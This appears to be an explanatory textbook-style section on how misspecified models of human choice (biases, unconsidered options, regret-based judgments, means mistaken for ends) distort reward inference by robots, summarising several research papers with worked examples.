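A complete list of features doesn't help if the robot misunderstands how people choose. In a short talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) called the noisy-choice model useful but completely wrong. The model treats human mistakes as random, but many are systematic. For example, people tend to overvalue the near future and underestimate how long a task will take.

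*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test what happens when a robot ignores a person's biases. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made it harder to learn what they wanted and sometimes made it easier. Assuming noisy choice for everyone did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without considering another one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

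No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the gap between assumed and actual behaviour with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

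Even an arbitrarily small difference between how the robot's model predicts a person will behave and how they actually behave can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a true reward whose squared distance from the inferred one is more than half of the largest possible.

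For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes whether they like high or low numbers. The person picks 1, so the robot infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1 than the robot's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the model is still almost perfect on average. The example is contrived, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the action the robot happened to observe.

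The encouraging result rules out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. If both the real person and the model satisfy this, then:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The constant c is larger when the probabilities of actions change more sharply with the parameters. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error.

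Fairly ordinary behaviour can violate the assumption of log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. In her talk, Dragan said that log-concavity is probably not true of people, "but almost". The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data, although several often do.

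In simulations with short-sighted and overconfident people, the error in the reward the robot inferred grew gradually with the error in its model of the person. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the robot's assumed model step by step from near-perfect piloting to this policy. As they did, the robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This was an easy test, because the robot had to infer only one number and the researchers pooled all ten players into a single policy.

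### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also has a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

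They simulated such mistakes in grids with lava. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some that the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
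| No | Added some that the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The last row has a high average because of a few very large regrets, the worst being 24.7. Suppose a person can choose only between routes that cross 9 and 10 cells of lava, and takes the one with 9. The robot doesn't know about the 10-cell route but believes the person could have taken routes with 2 or 5. To the robot, the person seems to have chosen the route with the most lava, so it infers that they like lava.

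Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because that makes this reversal less likely. Assuming too many can still cause errors, as in the peanut example, where the robot assumes an option the shopper never considered.

### Judging unfinished trajectories

Comparison queries often show short clips instead of complete trajectories. The standard model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider what each clip leads to. In one of their example clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first, although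 most would probably prefer the second.

Their alternative scores each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, this regret is:

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

Here V is the most reward the car can still earn from a given state. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts safe (V = 0), loses nothing during the clip, and ends where a crash is unavoidable (V = −100), so its regret is 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome (V = −1), loses 1, and ends safe (V = 0), so its regret is 0.

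The researchers collected people's preferences between clips from a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the standard model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. They also proved that, given unlimited answers generated by the regret model, a robot can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The standard model does not guarantee this in several common situations. However, the regret model makes the demanding assumption that people can recognize the best decision when they see it.

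### Mistaking means for ends

A robot can also learn to value the wrong things when people choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

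They analyse a problem with three states, which a coffee robot can illustrate. The robot waits for orders, and one arrives on 1% of steps. It then heats the machine, which costs 1 per step in electricity. From there it can keep heating, or it can serve the coffee, which is worth 100, and go back to waiting. People prefer clips that end with the machine heating to clips that end with the robot waiting, because they can see that coffee is on its way. Suppose the robot concludes that heating is worth 2 per step instead of −1.

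| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Serve every order | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Keep heating and never serve | −1.00 | 2.00 |

An average cycle takes 102 steps, 100 of which the robot spends waiting, so a reward of 100 averages about 1 point per step. A 3-point error for heating is small compared with the 100 points for serving, but enough to produce the worst possible behaviour.

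Marklund and colleagues prove this more generally for their three-state problem. If the real goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again, a robot whose learned reward includes even a little of a state's future value will never reach that goal. They also show that this mixing happens when people judge single steps partly by where they lead. The standard method then learns each state's future value and treats it as the reward, even with unlimited data. The added value resembles the hints that designers add to rewards, but it comes from people's sincere answers.

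The theorem covers only this small problem, but something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related error, in which people judge clips by regret but the software assumes they judge by total reward. The software then learns how much worse each action is than the best one. When actions have predictable results, this quantity equals the true reward plus V(next state) − V(current state). That is the same form as potential-based shaping, so a robot that learned it exactly would still behave as well as possible. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents that learned it only approximately did badly in a set of test tasks.

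### Learning biases from data

If the standard model of people is wrong, a robot could try to learn a better one from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea, starting from an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann. A person's behaviour depends on both their reward and how they plan, so if the robot assumes nothing about the planning, any reward is consistent with the behaviour. For instance, the person's planner might ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour the robot observed.

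A robot can't work out what a person wants just by assuming that the person plans the same way in every task. Someone who always takes a path around laptops when carrying coffee may be trying to protect the laptops and succeeding, or trying to spill coffee on them and always doing the opposite of what would work. Both explanations predict the same movements in every kitchen, so more demonstrations can't show which is right. To tell them apart, the robot needs an additional assumption, such as that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

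Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. In the first version, the robot was given the person's reward in some tasks, learned from those tasks how the person planned, and used this to infer the reward in the other tasks. In the second, it assumed that the person's planning was close to optimal. Both versions used a neural network to represent the planning.

In tests with simulated people, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, robots would need to combine data with what is already known about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss of accuracy, but they wouldn't remove the need for an outside assumption.

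### Staying uncertain about the person

A robot can also avoid committing to one model of people and hold a belief over several, just as it does for objectives:

P(w, m | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w, m) × P(w) × P(m)

Here m is the model of how the person chooses. Bobu and colleagues used a simple case, a joint belief over the weights and β.

This can help even when the evidence doesn't settle which model is right. Suppose the coffee robot thinks it equally likely that people value heating for its own sake (+2 per step) and that they value it only because coffee follows (−1 per step). Heating forever then earns an average of 0.5 per step, while serving every order earns about 0.99, so the robot serves the coffee. It would make the wrong choice only if it gave the first explanation a probability above about 66%.

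If both explanations predict the same answers to every clip, more clips won't change this probability, and the robot's behaviour will depend on its designer's initial assumptions. The robot can avoid having to choose between the standard model and the regret model of Knox and colleagues by showing people complete deliveries from the same starting point. This works because, in tasks with predictable results, the two models make the same predictions for trajectories that start in the same state and continue until the task is over. However, complete deliveries take longer to watch.

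A robot's belief over models of a person can include only models somebody has thought of. Dragan said she had worked on modelling people for a long time and had made very little progress. She hoped that large AI models, which have learned a lot about human behaviour, could help. An AI model might predict that a shopper would overlook the cheaper peanuts, or that a player would misjudge gravity. But better predictions would not make it easier to tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour.
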